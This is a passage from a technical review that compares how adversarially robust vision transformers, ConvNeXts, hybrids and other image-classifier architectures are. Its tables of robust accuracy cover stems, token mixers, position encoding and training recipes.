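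The tie also depends on the stem. When Singh and colleagues gave both networks a convolutional stem, ViT-S reached 48.1% and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S 45.9%. The ViT was then ahead under all four recipes, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Attention may therefore provide an advantage that the patch embedding had hidden, but the evidence comes from one pair of small networks.

### Pooling and fully connected layers

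If a network can do without attention, a simpler token mixer might also be enough. PoolFormer averages each token with its neighbours, an operation with no learned weights. MLP-Mixer's fully connected layers link all positions, but their weights don't change with the input. Under standard training, Benz and colleagues and Tang and colleagues found Mixer-B/16 about as robust as ViT-B/16 to some very small perturbations.

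In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained 20 designs on CIFAR-10, using the same augmentation, optimizer (AdamW) and number of epochs (100) for each. They used PGD at 8/255 as the training attack, and the table shows results for five of the networks at the same radius.

| Network | Token mixer | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
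|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | attention | 9.8M | 78.8% | 38.0% |
| PoolFormer | pooling | 11.4M | 73.7% | 38.9% |
| ResNeXt | convolution | 9.1M | 87.1% | 42.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | fully connected | 0.7M | 62.9% | 31.8% |
| DenseNet | convolution | 1.1M | 83.2% | 44.0% |

PoolFormer was at least as robust as the ViT, although it has no mechanism for selecting which tokens to combine. MLP-Mixer did worse, but it had only a fourteenth of the ViT's parameters. Liu and colleagues did not equalize the sizes because training collapsed when they did. Mixer's size alone probably does not explain its score, since DenseNet, a CNN with 1.1 million parameters, scored 12 points higher.

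The two CNNs' lead may not carry over to larger images. ResNeXt was also far more accurate than the ViT after standard training (95.6% against 86.7%), and Mo and colleagues had already found that CIFAR-10's low resolution seems to put transformers at a disadvantage. PVTv2, a transformer whose grid shrinks in stages, scored 38.2% with 4-pixel patches, 44.0% with 2-pixel patches and 46.6% with 1-pixel patches, the last of which is higher than any CNN's score in the study. For the ViT, going from 8-pixel to 4-pixel patches added 3 points, and going to 2-pixel patches added nothing. The 8.4 points that PVTv2 gained from smaller patches were much more than the difference between the ViT, which uses attention, and PoolFormer, which uses pooling.

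Liu and colleagues also varied the amount of attention within CoAtNet, a hybrid with four stages that can each use convolution or attention. They kept convolution in the first stage and changed the other three.

| Stages with attention | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 79.1% | 35.6% |
| second | 78.7% | 34.6% |
| second and third | 77.8% | 37.9% |
| second, third and fourth | 74.3% | 37.3% |

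Two stages of attention raised robust accuracy by 2.3 points over none, but one stage lowered it slightly, and a third added nothing. Clean accuracy fell with each added stage. Liu and colleagues report that attention helps mainly against attacks not used in training, which is separate from robustness at the training radius.

### Ten versions of a small transformer

Researchers have studied position embeddings, attention heads and the class token more closely under standard training. In *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021) started from DeiT-Ti, which has 5.7 million parameters, changed one part at a time and retrained each version on ImageNet. They attacked each one with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and five-step PGD, both at a radius of one brightness step.

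| Change to DeiT-Ti | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 72.2% | 22.3% | 6.2% |
| no position embeddings | 68.3% | 15.8% | 3.6% |
| convolutional patch embedding | 73.6% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| patch embedding of T2T-ViT, which merges neighbouring tokens | 74.9% | 25.4% | 4.7% |
| attention only within local windows | 69.1% | 21.0% | 9.0% |
| eight attention heads instead of three | 73.9% | 25.2% | 8.2% |
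| coarser grid in the last two blocks | 74.8% | 24.3% | 6.8% |
| finer grids in the first four blocks, coarser in the last two | 76.4% | 17.5% | 1.9% |
| convolution inside the fully connected part of each block | 73.9% | 31.9% | 12.7% |
| average of all tokens instead of a class token | 72.4% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

FGSM and PGD give conflicting results for two of the changes. Mao and colleagues, who based their main conclusions on FGSM, reported that local windows harm robustness and that T2T-ViT's patch embedding is the best of the three. PGD is the stronger attack, so its results deserve more weight. Under PGD, local windows raised accuracy from 6.2% to 9.0%, and T2T-ViT's embedding lowered it to 4.7%.

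The last two changes roughly doubled accuracy under PGD. One adds a depthwise convolution, which lets neighbouring tokens exchange information in the part of the block that otherwise processes each token alone. The other averages over all tokens. Mao and colleagues attribute its gain to translation invariance, because the average doesn't depend on where in the image a feature appears.

With the total width held constant, adding attention heads helped up to eight, but twelve did slightly worse. Mao and colleagues suggest that more heads capture finer detail.

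The grid results show that testing models with standard training at a tiny attack radius may reveal little about how they compare after adversarial training. With standard training, fine early grids gave DeiT-Ti its highest clean accuracy and its lowest PGD accuracy. ConvNeXt-T also starts on a fine grid, but after adversarial training by Singh and colleagues it was more robust at 4/255 than ViT-S, which keeps a coarse grid throughout (48.6% against 44.0%).

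### Position information

Removing the position embeddings from DeiT-Ti lowered clean accuracy by 3.9 percentage points and accuracy under PGD by 2.6. The drop in clean accuracy explains only part of the drop under PGD, because accuracy under PGD also fell as a share of clean accuracy, from 8.6% to 5.3%. Accuracy on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch fell from 20.3% to 12.0%. Mao and colleagues infer that the network needs position information to learn shapes, which stay the same when texture changes.

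The position encoding method mattered much less. The comparison covered learned embeddings, fixed sine and cosine patterns, learned relative positions and a scheme that computes position information from the image. Clean accuracy ranged only from 71.8% to 72.4%, and PGD accuracy from 5.3% to 6.2%. The image-based scheme did worst under PGD, plausibly because an attacker who changes the pixels also changes the position information.

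Mao and colleagues then designed a scheme of their own, position-aware attention scaling. It multiplies every attention score by a learned number that depends only on the positions of the two tokens:

$$\text{softmax}\left(QK^{\top}\odot\frac{W_p}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $W_p$ holds one number for each pair of positions, and $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. A small number in $W_p$ damps the scores of a pair that rarely matters, which should keep an attack from drawing attention to irrelevant regions. The measured gain over ordinary position embeddings in the same layers was at most 0.6 points under FGSM.

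### The combined design

The Robust Vision Transformer (RVT) combines five of these changes: a convolutional patch embedding, a coarser token grid at the end, a better-chosen number of attention heads, convolution in the fully connected part, and averaging the tokens instead of using a class token. The smallest version, RVT-Ti, has 8.6 million parameters and reached 78.4% clean accuracy, 34.8% under FGSM and 11.7% under PGD.

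The effects of the changes were not additive when Mao and colleagues tested them, although the researchers write that they are. The added convolution and the averaging raised accuracy under PGD by 6.5 and 5.8 points when tested separately, or 12.3 in total, but all five changes together raised it by only 5.5. DeiT-Ti with the added convolution alone was slightly more robust than the complete RVT-Ti (12.7% against 11.7%), though less accurate on clean images.

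A second version, RVT-Ti*, adds position-aware scaling and patch-wise augmentation, which applies random crops, flips and noise to each patch separately. It scored 42.7% under FGSM and 18.9% under PGD. Since the scaling contributes so little, most of this gain comes from training rather than architecture.

At the size of DeiT-S, the RVT design raised accuracy under PGD attack from 16.7% to 26.2%. But two ResNet-50s with the same number of parameters differed by more in the same comparison, scoring 0.9% and 12.5%. None of these networks had adversarial training, so RVT's advantage may not hold at a perturbation size of 4/255.

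### Massive activations in the class token

A newer explanation of robustness also involves the class token. It concerns massive activations, a handful of numbers inside a network that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found that in a ViT these activations occur in the class token, and argue that they simplify the network's response to small changes.

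The argument treats the network as a set of linear pieces. With ReLU, the network is linear as long as no neuron's input crosses zero. For a neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the distance from an internal representation $x$ to this boundary is

$$\frac{|w^{\top}x+b|}{\|w\|}$$

If one entry of $x$ is huge and $w$ gives it enough weight, the distance to the boundary is large, so a small perturbation is unlikely to cross it. This alone doesn't make a network robust, because a linear function can still be steep. The proof also covers only fully connected networks with shortcuts and no attention or normalization.

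Fahradyan and colleagues tested the idea on a ViT-Tiny with standard training, using an attack radius of 0.0025, or about 0.6 of a brightness step. They set the four largest activations to zero and measured the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack, whether right or wrong. This share fell from 39.8% to 21.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 71.9% to 59.4%. Setting four random activations to zero changed almost nothing.

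The scores without random choices are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each comes from a sample of 128 images and has an uncertainty of about four points. The drop is larger than that, but the random control is weak. An ordinary activation is small, so setting it to zero changes little, whereas removing the largest values puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. Earlier work on language models, which Fahradyan and colleagues cite, found that replacing massive activations with their average value does little harm. The same replacement in a ViT would show whether robustness depends on these activations or falls whenever the network is severely disrupted.

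Mao and colleagues found that DeiT-Ti became more robust without a class token. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Fahradyan and colleagues' results, because Mao and colleagues retrained the network, so it could adapt, while Fahradyan and colleagues altered one that was already trained. Networks without a class token can also develop massive activations. Fahradyan and colleagues found them in a ResNet18, so they are not a feature unique to transformers that could explain a gap between the two families.

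### Transformer parts in a CNN

*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* moves parts of a transformer into a ResNet and disputes Bai and colleagues' view that self-attention gives transformers their advantage on images that differ from the training data. Every small network in the study trained for 300 epochs with DeiT's recipe and needed about as much computation as DeiT-S. The table follows ResNet-DW, a ResNet with depthwise convolutions, through three successive changes. A lower ImageNet-C score is better.

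| Network | Clean accuracy | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C error score | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-DW | 79.7% | 10.6% | 50.1 | 29.1% |
| + 16 × 16 patches as input | 78.5% | 17.0% | 44.3 | 32.0% |
| + 11 × 11 filters instead of 3 × 3 | 79.0% | 18.8% | 42.5 | 32.4% |
| + one activation and one normalization layer per block instead of three | 79.4% | 18.6% | 42.3 | 33.0% |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 16.2% | 42.8 | 29.1% |

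The finished CNN, which has no attention, did better than DeiT-S on all three sets of shifted images. Most of the gain came from using large patches. With 4 × 4 patches, the ImageNet-C error rose slightly, to 51.2. Larger filters, which imitate the wide reach of attention, brought a smaller improvement.

Whether removing activation layers helped depended on which one was kept. In a variant that starts each block with the depthwise convolution, keeping only the second activation gave 80.1% clean accuracy, compared with 67.8% when keeping only the first.

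These benchmarks contain corrupted, stylized or redrawn images rather than adversarial examples, and the same design changes can have different effects under attack. In Croce and Hein's adversarially trained networks, the patch stem helped only in combination with other changes, although its patches were probably the smaller 4 × 4 kind that ConvNeXt uses. Reducing the number of activation and normalization layers lowered robust accuracy from 33.3% to 31.5%, a difference within the uncertainty of the test. The contrast is clearest for the convolutional stem, which gave ResNet-DW a higher error score on ImageNet-C than 16 × 16 patches did (48.4 against 44.3) but made both ViT-S and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S more robust in Singh and colleagues' adversarial training.

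## Convolutional stems and hybrid designs

The first stage of a network, called the stem, turns pixels into the tokens or grid cells that later layers process. When Singh and colleagues adversarially trained ViT-S, replacing its patch stem with a few small convolutions raised robust accuracy at 4/255 by about 4 percentage points. Accuracy against l1 and l2 attacks, which the training had not included, rose by more than 11 points. Hybrid designs such as XCiT and CoAtNet also combine convolution and attention after the stem.

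### From pixels to tokens

A ViT's patch stem applies one linear map to separate 16 × 16 patches, so each pixel contributes to only one token. In *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, Xiao and colleagues (2021) replaced this map with a short stack of 3 × 3 convolutions, each followed by batch normalization and ReLU, and a final 1 × 1 convolution. They removed one transformer block to offset the extra computation. They aimed to make standard training easier, and found that the stem made it more stable and less sensitive to the choice of optimizer and settings.

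Singh and colleagues adapted this stem for adversarial training. Their version for ViT-S has four 3 × 3 convolutions with a stride of 2, so each filter moves two cells at a time and halves the grid's height and width. Layer normalization and GELU follow each convolution.

| Stage | Grid | Numbers per cell |
|---|---|---|
| image | 224 × 224 | 3 |
| first convolution | 112 × 112 | 48 |
| second convolution | 56 × 56 | 96 |
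| third convolution | 28 × 28 | 192 |
| fourth convolution | 14 × 14 | 384 |

The convolutional stem produces the same 14 × 14 grid of tokens as the patch stem, but each token depends on a window of 31 × 31 pixels, so the windows of neighbouring tokens overlap by 15 pixels. The convolutional stem adds 3.3% to the parameters of ViT-S and 8.1% to its computation.

ConvNeXt also has a patch stem, but its patches are only 4 × 4 pixels. Singh and colleagues replaced it with two 3 × 3 convolutions with a stride of 2, again with layer normalization and GELU. This increases ConvNeXt-T's parameters by 0.1% and its computation by 2.9%.

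### Robustness in three norms

All of these networks were trained only against l-infinity attacks at 4/255. Singh and colleagues then tested them with AutoAttack in all three norms at the usual radii. Each cell gives two results after 300 epochs of training, first with the patch stem and then with the convolutional stem.

| Network | Clean accuracy | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 69.2%, 72.5% | 44.0%, 48.1% | 37.5%, 50.4% | 15.1%, 26.7% |
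| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 69.0%, 70.2% | 44.2%, 45.9% | 36.6%, 49.2% | 14.9%, 27.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 72.4%, 72.7% | 48.6%, 49.5% | 38.0%, 48.4% | 14.9%, 24.5% |

The l1 and l2 gains are about 10 points or more for every network. The l-infinity gain is clear for ViT-S but only 0.9 points for ConvNeXt-T. That is close to the uncertainty of the test, although ConvNeXt-T also gained slightly under the three other recipes.

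Singh and colleagues trained the networks with a convolutional stem on clean images for an extra 100 epochs, because no published models with this stem existed. They started the stem from random weights and copied the other weights from the patch-stem models. The extra training cannot be the main reason for the gains, because they also appeared when both versions started from random weights. In those runs, the stem raised ConvNeXt-T from 28.9% to 40.2% in l2 and from 8.8% to 18.6% in l1. The gains for ViT-S were smaller, from 35.5% to 39.2% in l2 and from 15.1% to 20.4% in l1.

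The gain from a convolutional stem also depends on the rest of the training recipe. When ConvNeXt-T started from a network with standard training and used only random crops, its robust accuracy against l2 attacks was 42.4% with either stem. Adding heavy augmentation lowered this to 38.1% with the patch stem and raised it to 47.8% with the convolutional stem. For this network, at least part of the convolutional stem's l2 advantage therefore comes from how the network responds to augmentation.

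### Smaller gains in larger networks

Singh and colleagues also trained larger models for 50 epochs with heavy augmentation. The table shows how many percentage points robust accuracy changed in these models when a convolutional stem replaced the patch stem.

| Network | Parameters | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 22M | +4.8 | +9.8 | +9.7 |
| ViT-M | 39M | +1.6 | +1.5 | −1.1 |
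| ViT-B | 87M | +2.6 | +2.2 | −1.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29M | +1.0 | +9.7 | +9.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50M | +0.1 | +7.0 | +6.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89M | 0.0 | +1.5 | +1.1 |

The large l1 and l2 gains occur mostly in the smaller networks. Singh and colleagues write that the convolutional stem improves robustness to seen and unseen attacks in the medium-sized models, but ViT-M did slightly worse in l1 with it, as did ViT-B. The larger ViTs had less room to improve, since they already scored 49% to 52% in l2 with the patch stem. The sizes are not exactly comparable, because ViT-M started from a model trained with a different method and ConvNeXt-B's stem has a third convolution.

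Singh and colleagues also made the opposite change to InternImage, a CNN whose filters can shift their sampling points according to the image, by replacing its convolutional stem with a patch stem. This left l-infinity accuracy at 47.0%, while l2 accuracy fell from 48.5% to 47.2% and l1 accuracy from 25.9% to 24.5%. They take this as further support for the convolutional stem. The drops agree in direction with the ConvNeXt-T results, but they are only about an eighth as large and not much greater than the uncertainty of the test.

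### Overlap, gradual downsampling or easier training

Unlike a patch stem, a convolutional stem has overlapping windows and shrinks the image gradually, and it may also be easier to train. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested the first two differences on a ResNet-50. They trained each version against one-step attacks and evaluated it with PGD-10 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

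| Stem | Accuracy under PGD-10 at 4/255 |
|---|---|
| original: 7 × 7 filters with stride 2, then max-pooling | 30.6% |
| 4 × 4 filters, stride 4 (no overlap) | 31.7% |
| 2 × 2 filters, stride 2 (no overlap) | 31.9% |
| 4 × 4 filters, stride 3 | 32.4% |
| 4 × 4 filters, stride 2 | 32.8% |
| 4 × 4 filters, stride 1 | 33.2% |
| original filters, with later downsampling instead of max-pooling | 33.1% |

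Overlap seems to matter more than gradual downsampling. Enlarging the filters from 2 × 2 to 4 × 4 at a stride of 2 makes them overlap and adds 0.9 points, while cutting the stride from 4 to 2 without overlap adds only 0.2. The original stem has overlapping filters but did worst, and it improved by 2.5 points when Peng and colleagues removed the pooling step. Widening the original stem from 64 to 96 channels added 1.5 points, so width can matter as much as overlap.

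These experiments measure only l-infinity robustness, where ConvNeXt-T gained little from its new stem. For the other norms, Singh and colleagues' own tests of stem designs are more informative. They tried these versions on ConvNeXt-T:

| Convolutions in the stem | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, stride 4 (the patch stem) | 46.5% | 38.1% | 14.9% |
| 7 × 7, stride 4 | 46.6% | 38.4% | 17.6% |
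| 7 × 7, stride 4; then 3 × 3, stride 1 | 43.6% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| 7 × 7, stride 2; then 3 × 3, stride 2 | 47.6% | 38.8% | 18.7% |
| 5 × 5, stride 2; then 3 × 3, stride 2 | 47.4% | 44.2% | 21.2% |
| 3 × 3, stride 2; then 3 × 3, stride 2 | 46.2% | 47.8% | 27.7% |

Overlap alone (second row) left l2 accuracy almost unchanged, and adding gradual downsampling with a 7 × 7 first filter did little more. The large l2 gains came only with smaller first filters. But the new stems started from random weights, while the patch stem had already received standard training. When Singh and colleagues pretrained the last two versions on clean images, the difference between them became negligible.

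For ViT-S, a stem with two 7 × 7 convolutions and a stride of 4 scored 46.2% in l2, almost the same as the stem with four 3 × 3 convolutions (46.3%) and far above the patch stem (37.4%), so small filters do not explain the results. The 3 × 3 stem was better than the 7 × 7 stem in l-infinity (43.3% against 40.3%) but worse in l1 (27.0% against 32.3%). Therefore, no single feature of the stem accounts for the gains in both networks and all three norms.

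Easier training is a plausible explanation for the gains in ViTs, which often fail early in adversarial training. *Scaled ReLU Matters for Training Vision Transformers* (2021) attributes the stability of convolutional stems to their combination of normalization and ReLU, which it says also makes the tokens more diverse. Singh and colleagues' stem uses GELU and a different normalization, so this explanation would have to hold for those components too. Easier training explains the ConvNeXt-T results less well. A network that trains better should improve most against the attack it trains on, but ConvNeXt-T gained about one point against that attack and ten points against l1 and l2 attacks.

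*Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers* (2022) describes a stem that would help distinguish between these explanations. It keeps the 16 × 16 patches separate. In standard training, it matches the accuracy of a convolutional stem while adding 0.8% more computation rather than 7.5%, so overlap is unnecessary for the gain in clean accuracy. If adversarial training with this stem also produced the l1 and l2 gains, overlap would be unnecessary for those too.

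### When a patch stem helped

Croce and Hein found what looks like the opposite result. In their adversarially trained ResNet-50, a patch stem in place of the original stem raised l2 accuracy from 16.7% to 35.4%, with almost no change in l-infinity. They conjecture that the patch stem reduces the dimension of the input. For a perturbation $x$ with $d$ values,

$$\|x\|_\infty\le\|x\|_2\le\sqrt{d}\,\|x\|_\infty$$

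so the two norms are closer together when $d$ is small, and training against one should help more against the other.

The conjecture has two weaknesses. A 4 × 4 patch contains 48 numbers, and a ResNet-50 stem normally turns each patch into 64, so the amount of data grows instead of shrinking. The conjecture also doesn't explain why overlapping convolutions should do better than separate patches in a ConvNeXt.

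The two results are compatible because the convolutional stems are different. Croce and Hein removed a 7 × 7 convolution and a pooling step, whereas Singh and colleagues added a stack of small convolutions without pooling. Peng and colleagues also found that a patch stem improves on the original ResNet stem and that a convolutional stem without pooling improves on both, though only in l-infinity. The evidence thus favours particular convolutional stems rather than convolution in general. Singh and colleagues, whose group includes Croce and Hein, leave open what causes the l1 and l2 gains.

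Small filters can also make training less reliable. In *RobArch* (2023), an earlier study by Peng and colleagues, ResNet-50s with 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 filters in the first layer overfitted to one-step attacks and ended with no robustness. However, Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-T with the 3 × 3 stem against one-step attacks, starting from a network given standard training, and it reached 46.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.5% after two-step training.

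### XCiT and attention between channels

XCiT has convolutions inside every block. Its attention also works differently from a ViT's. If $Q$, $K$ and $V$ have one row per token and one column per channel, ordinary attention computes $QK^{\top}$, which compares every token with every other. XCiT's cross-covariance attention compares channels instead:

$$\text{XCA}(Q,K,V)=V\,\text{softmax}\left(\frac{\hat K^{\top}\hat Q}{\tau}\right)$$

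The hats mean that each column is scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is a learned temperature. The softmax gives a table of weights with one row and one column per channel. Each new channel is a weighted average of the old channels, with the same weights at every position. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens rather than its square.

In this operation, tokens influence each other only through the shared weights, which depend on the whole image. Each block therefore also has two depthwise convolutions, which pass information directly between neighbouring patches.

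With their light recipe, Debenedetti and colleagues obtained 41.78% accuracy under AutoAttack for XCiT-S12 and 37.90% for DeiT-S (Singh and colleagues list the latter, as ViT-S, at 37.88%). Clean accuracy was 72.3% for XCiT-S12 and 66.8% for DeiT-S. The two networks are close in size and need almost the same computation. XCiT-S12 also led when Debenedetti and colleagues trained and tested both networks with l2 attacks at a radius of 3 (39.9% against 36.2%).

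Whether DeiT-S or XCiT-S12 is ahead depends on the training recipe. With DeiT's heavy recipe, DeiT-S led by 4 points. On a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, however, XCiT-S12 reached 54.8% accuracy under APGD even with the heavy recipe, against 33.3% for DeiT-S. Its clean accuracy was also much higher (85.1% against 62.5%), which suggests that its built-in bias toward local patterns helps most when training data is scarce.

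XCiT differs from DeiT in its attention, its convolutions and how it forms the class token, so the comparison does not show which change helped. A model can reach XCiT's level of robustness without convolutions in every block. Singh and colleagues' ViT-S with a convolutional stem reached 44.3% after 50 epochs with light augmentation, although it had the advantages of starting from a trained network and using two-step attacks.

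### CoAtNet and the 2025 benchmark

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *CoAtNet*, combine the two operations in another way. The early stages of their network use convolution and the later ones use attention. The attention layers also borrow from convolution, by adding a learned weight for each relative position to the attention score before the softmax:

$$y_i=\sum_j\text{softmax}_j\left(x_i^{\top}x_j+w_{i-j}\right)x_j$$

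where $w_{i-j}$ is the weight for the relative position of tokens $i$ and $j$. Dai and colleagues designed the network for clean accuracy across datasets of different sizes, not for robustness.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares pre-trained networks, including CoAtNet, after adversarial fine-tuning on six small datasets. It tests each network on clean images, on common corruptions and under AutoAttack in three norms. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, ConvNeXt-B ranked first, and two CoAtNet-2 models with different pre-training ranked second and third. Their accuracy, averaged over all datasets and tests, was about 66%, 62% and 63%, respectively. The second-ranked model has a lower average than the third because the ranking is based on places, not average accuracy. ConvNeXt-B was pre-trained on ImageNet-22k and the CoAtNets on the smaller ImageNet-12k, so the gap may not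 come from architecture.

Hybrids are the benchmark's recommended choice among networks of 5 to 10 million parameters. CoaT-Tiny, a hybrid, came first, and EdgeNeXt took second and third place with two different training losses. EdgeNeXt is described as a hybrid in the text but listed as convolutional in the tables, so the evidence for hybrids as a class comes largely from CoaT. In the medium group, ConvNeXt-T took the top three places, ahead of CoAtNet-0.

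The benchmark also reports that hybrids generalize more uniformly, because their scores on different tests are more strongly correlated (0.87 on average, against 0.82 for attention-based networks and 0.74 for CNNs). This evidence is weak because it rests on only five pre-trained hybrids, ranging from very small to large. Larger networks tend to do better on every test, so size differences alone could produce much of the correlation.

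### Convolution before and after adversarial training

These results do not contradict Shao and colleagues, who found that convolutional modules reduced the robustness of transformers that had not been adversarially trained. Standard training rewards any pattern that improves clean accuracy, including fine patterns that a small perturbation can alter. Adversarial training penalizes reliance on such patterns, so a convolutional module can help the network without the same loss of robustness.

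The size of the convolutional module probably matters too. Shao and colleagues' clearest case was a ViT that took its patches from a ResNet. Xiao and colleagues count 40 convolutional layers in the stem of such a hybrid, compared with five to seven in their own. A light stem may do no harm even under standard training, since a convolutional patch embedding barely changed DeiT-Ti's accuracy under PGD in Mao and colleagues' experiments.

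## ConvNeXt against transformers in robust ImageNet training

ConvNeXt is a ResNet with most features of a transformer except attention, so it is the closest CNN counterpart to a transformer. At a perturbation size of 4/255, among networks of up to about 90 million parameters, the best ConvNeXts score about 1.5 points higher than the best plain ViTs of similar size. They score about the same as Swin, the transformer whose layout they copy.

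### How a ResNet became ConvNeXt

In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) started from a ResNet-50 and changed it step by step until it resembled Swin-T, a small Swin model. They first changed only the training recipe. Training for 300 epochs instead of 90, with AdamW and heavy augmentation, raised clean accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. They kept this recipe for every later step and averaged each result over three training runs.

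| Step | What changes | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| stage ratio | the four stages have 3, 3, 9 and 3 blocks instead of 3, 4, 6 and 3 | 79.4% |
| patch stem | separate 4 × 4 patches replace the 7 × 7 filters and pooling | 79.5% |
| depthwise convolution | each filter handles one channel, and the first stage grows from 64 to 96 channels | 80.5% |
| inverted bottleneck | each block widens fourfold in the middle instead of narrowing | 80.6% |
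| new order | the depthwise convolution moves to the start of the block | 79.9% |
| large kernels | the depthwise filters grow from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 | 80.6% |
| GELU | it replaces ReLU | 80.6% |
| fewer activations | each block keeps one | 81.3% |
| fewer normalization layers | each block keeps one | 81.4% |
| layer normalization | it replaces batch normalization | 81.5% |
| separate downsampling | extra layers between the stages shrink the grid | 82.0% |

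Like attention, a depthwise convolution mixes positions within each channel, and other layers mix the channels. The 7 × 7 filters are modeled on Swin's attention windows, which are at least that large. Batch normalization rescales each channel using statistics from a batch of training images, whereas layer normalization uses only the channel values at one position in one image.

The finished ConvNeXt-T was more accurate than Swin-T (82.0% against 81.3%) at about the same size and computation. Of the 5.9 points it gained over the original ResNet-50, 2.7 came from the training recipe. Computation per image varied between about 4 and 5.3 billion operations across the design steps, so the table does not isolate the effect of each step. For instance, the depthwise step also widened the network and increased its computation.

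### The steps that add robustness

Croce and Hein's adversarially trained networks follow the same path, in a slightly different order.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 28.1% |
| + patch stem and GELU | 64.4% | 33.4% |
| + depthwise convolution and greater width | 64.6% | 35.0% |
| + stage ratio | 66.3% | 35.5% |
| + inverted bottleneck | 66.0% | 33.3% |
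| + fewer activation and normalization layers | 64.6% | 31.5% |
| + layer normalization | 62.6% | 34.0% |
| + separate downsampling | 64.1% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T without Layer Scale | 65.2% | 36.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 65.2% | 37.9% |

Together, the steps add 9.8 points of robust accuracy. The patch stem and GELU jointly account for 5.3 of them, although neither adds much alone, and the depthwise convolution adds 1.6. Adding the inverted bottleneck and removing layers then lowers robust accuracy by 4 points, which the later steps recover. Layer Scale, which multiplies each block's output by learned numbers that start close to zero, adds the last 1.4. The table has no separate row for the 7 × 7 filters, which presumably account for some of the 2.1 points gained just before Layer Scale.

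The design changes that matter most for robustness differ from those that matter most for clean accuracy. In Liu, Mao and colleagues' standard training, the patch stem added 0.1 points of clean accuracy, GELU added nothing, and using fewer activations added 0.7. The gain in robustness also did not come from a better starting network, since Croce and Hein's ConvNeXt-T had a clean accuracy of 71.8% before adversarial training, close to their ResNet-50's 70.9%.

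Croce and Hein adversarially trained each version for only 16 epochs, so they also trained three of the networks for 100 epochs. A ResNet-50 with GELU scored 36.7%, one that also had the patch stem and depthwise convolutions scored 44.0%, and ConvNeXt-T scored 46.2%. The patch stem and depthwise convolutions therefore accounted for 7.3 of the 9.5 points between the GELU ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T. The comparison is slightly uneven because the modified ResNet needed up to three attack steps in training to avoid catastrophic overfitting, while the other two networks used at most two.

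These results suggest that Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, which tied at 35.5%, were both far from their limits. Changes to the convolutional design added about ten points, and a better training recipe and stem later added more than twelve to the same ViT architecture.

### The families compared at 4/255

Three studies trained ConvNeXts and transformers with a shared recipe: those of Debenedetti and colleagues, Singh and colleagues, and Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), whose benchmark is *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. The table gives each network's accuracy under AutoAttack on the same 5,000 ImageNet images, as Singh and colleagues list it. "Stem" marks a convolutional stem, and computation is in billions of operations per image.

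| Study | Network | Parameters | Computation | Epochs | Attack steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues | ConvNeXt-T | 28.6M | 4.5 | 110 | 1 | 44.40% |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | XCiT-S12 | 26.0M | 4.8 | 110 | 1 | 41.78% |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | DeiT-S | 22.1M | 4.6 | 110 | 1 | 37.88% |
| Singh and colleagues | ConvNeXt-T + stem | 28.6M | 4.6 | 300 | 2 | 49.46% |
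| Singh and colleagues | ViT-S + stem | 22.8M | 5.0 | 300 | 2 | 48.08% |
| Singh and colleagues | ConvNeXt-S + stem | 50.3M | 8.8 | 50 | 2 | 52.42% |
| Singh and colleagues | ViT-M + stem | 39.5M | 8.4 | 50 | 2 | 48.80% |
| Singh and colleagues | ConvNeXt-B + stem | 88.8M | 16.0 | 250 | 2 | 56.14% |
| Singh and colleagues | ViT-B + stem | 87.1M | 17.9 | 250 | 2 | 54.66% |
| Liu, Dong and colleagues | ConvNeXt-B | 88.6M | 15.4 | 300 | 3 | 55.82% |
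| Liu, Dong and colleagues | Swin-B | 87.7M | 15.5 | 300 | 3 | 56.16% |

Debenedetti and colleagues tuned their recipe on a small XCiT, which should favour the transformers, but ConvNeXt-T still did best among models of its size. It came within a point of XCiT-M12, which has 46 million parameters. When they trained and tested with l2 attacks, ConvNeXt-T scored 41.4%, 1.5 points more than XCiT-S12.

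In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the gap between the small networks, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S, depended heavily on the training recipe and the stem. The table shows ConvNeXt-T's lead in points when both networks had the same kind of stem.

| Recipe | Both with patch stems | Both with convolutional stems |
|---|---|---|
| random weights, random crops only, 50 epochs | +5.3 | +3.2 |
| + start from a trained standard network | +2.5 | −2.1 |
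| + heavy augmentation | +7.3 | +3.5 |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | +4.6 | +1.4 |

A study that used convolutional stems and stopped at the second recipe would have found the transformer ahead. ViTs gain more than ConvNeXts from longer training and from a convolutional stem, so early comparisons that trained models with patch stems for 50 epochs understate the robustness of ViTs.

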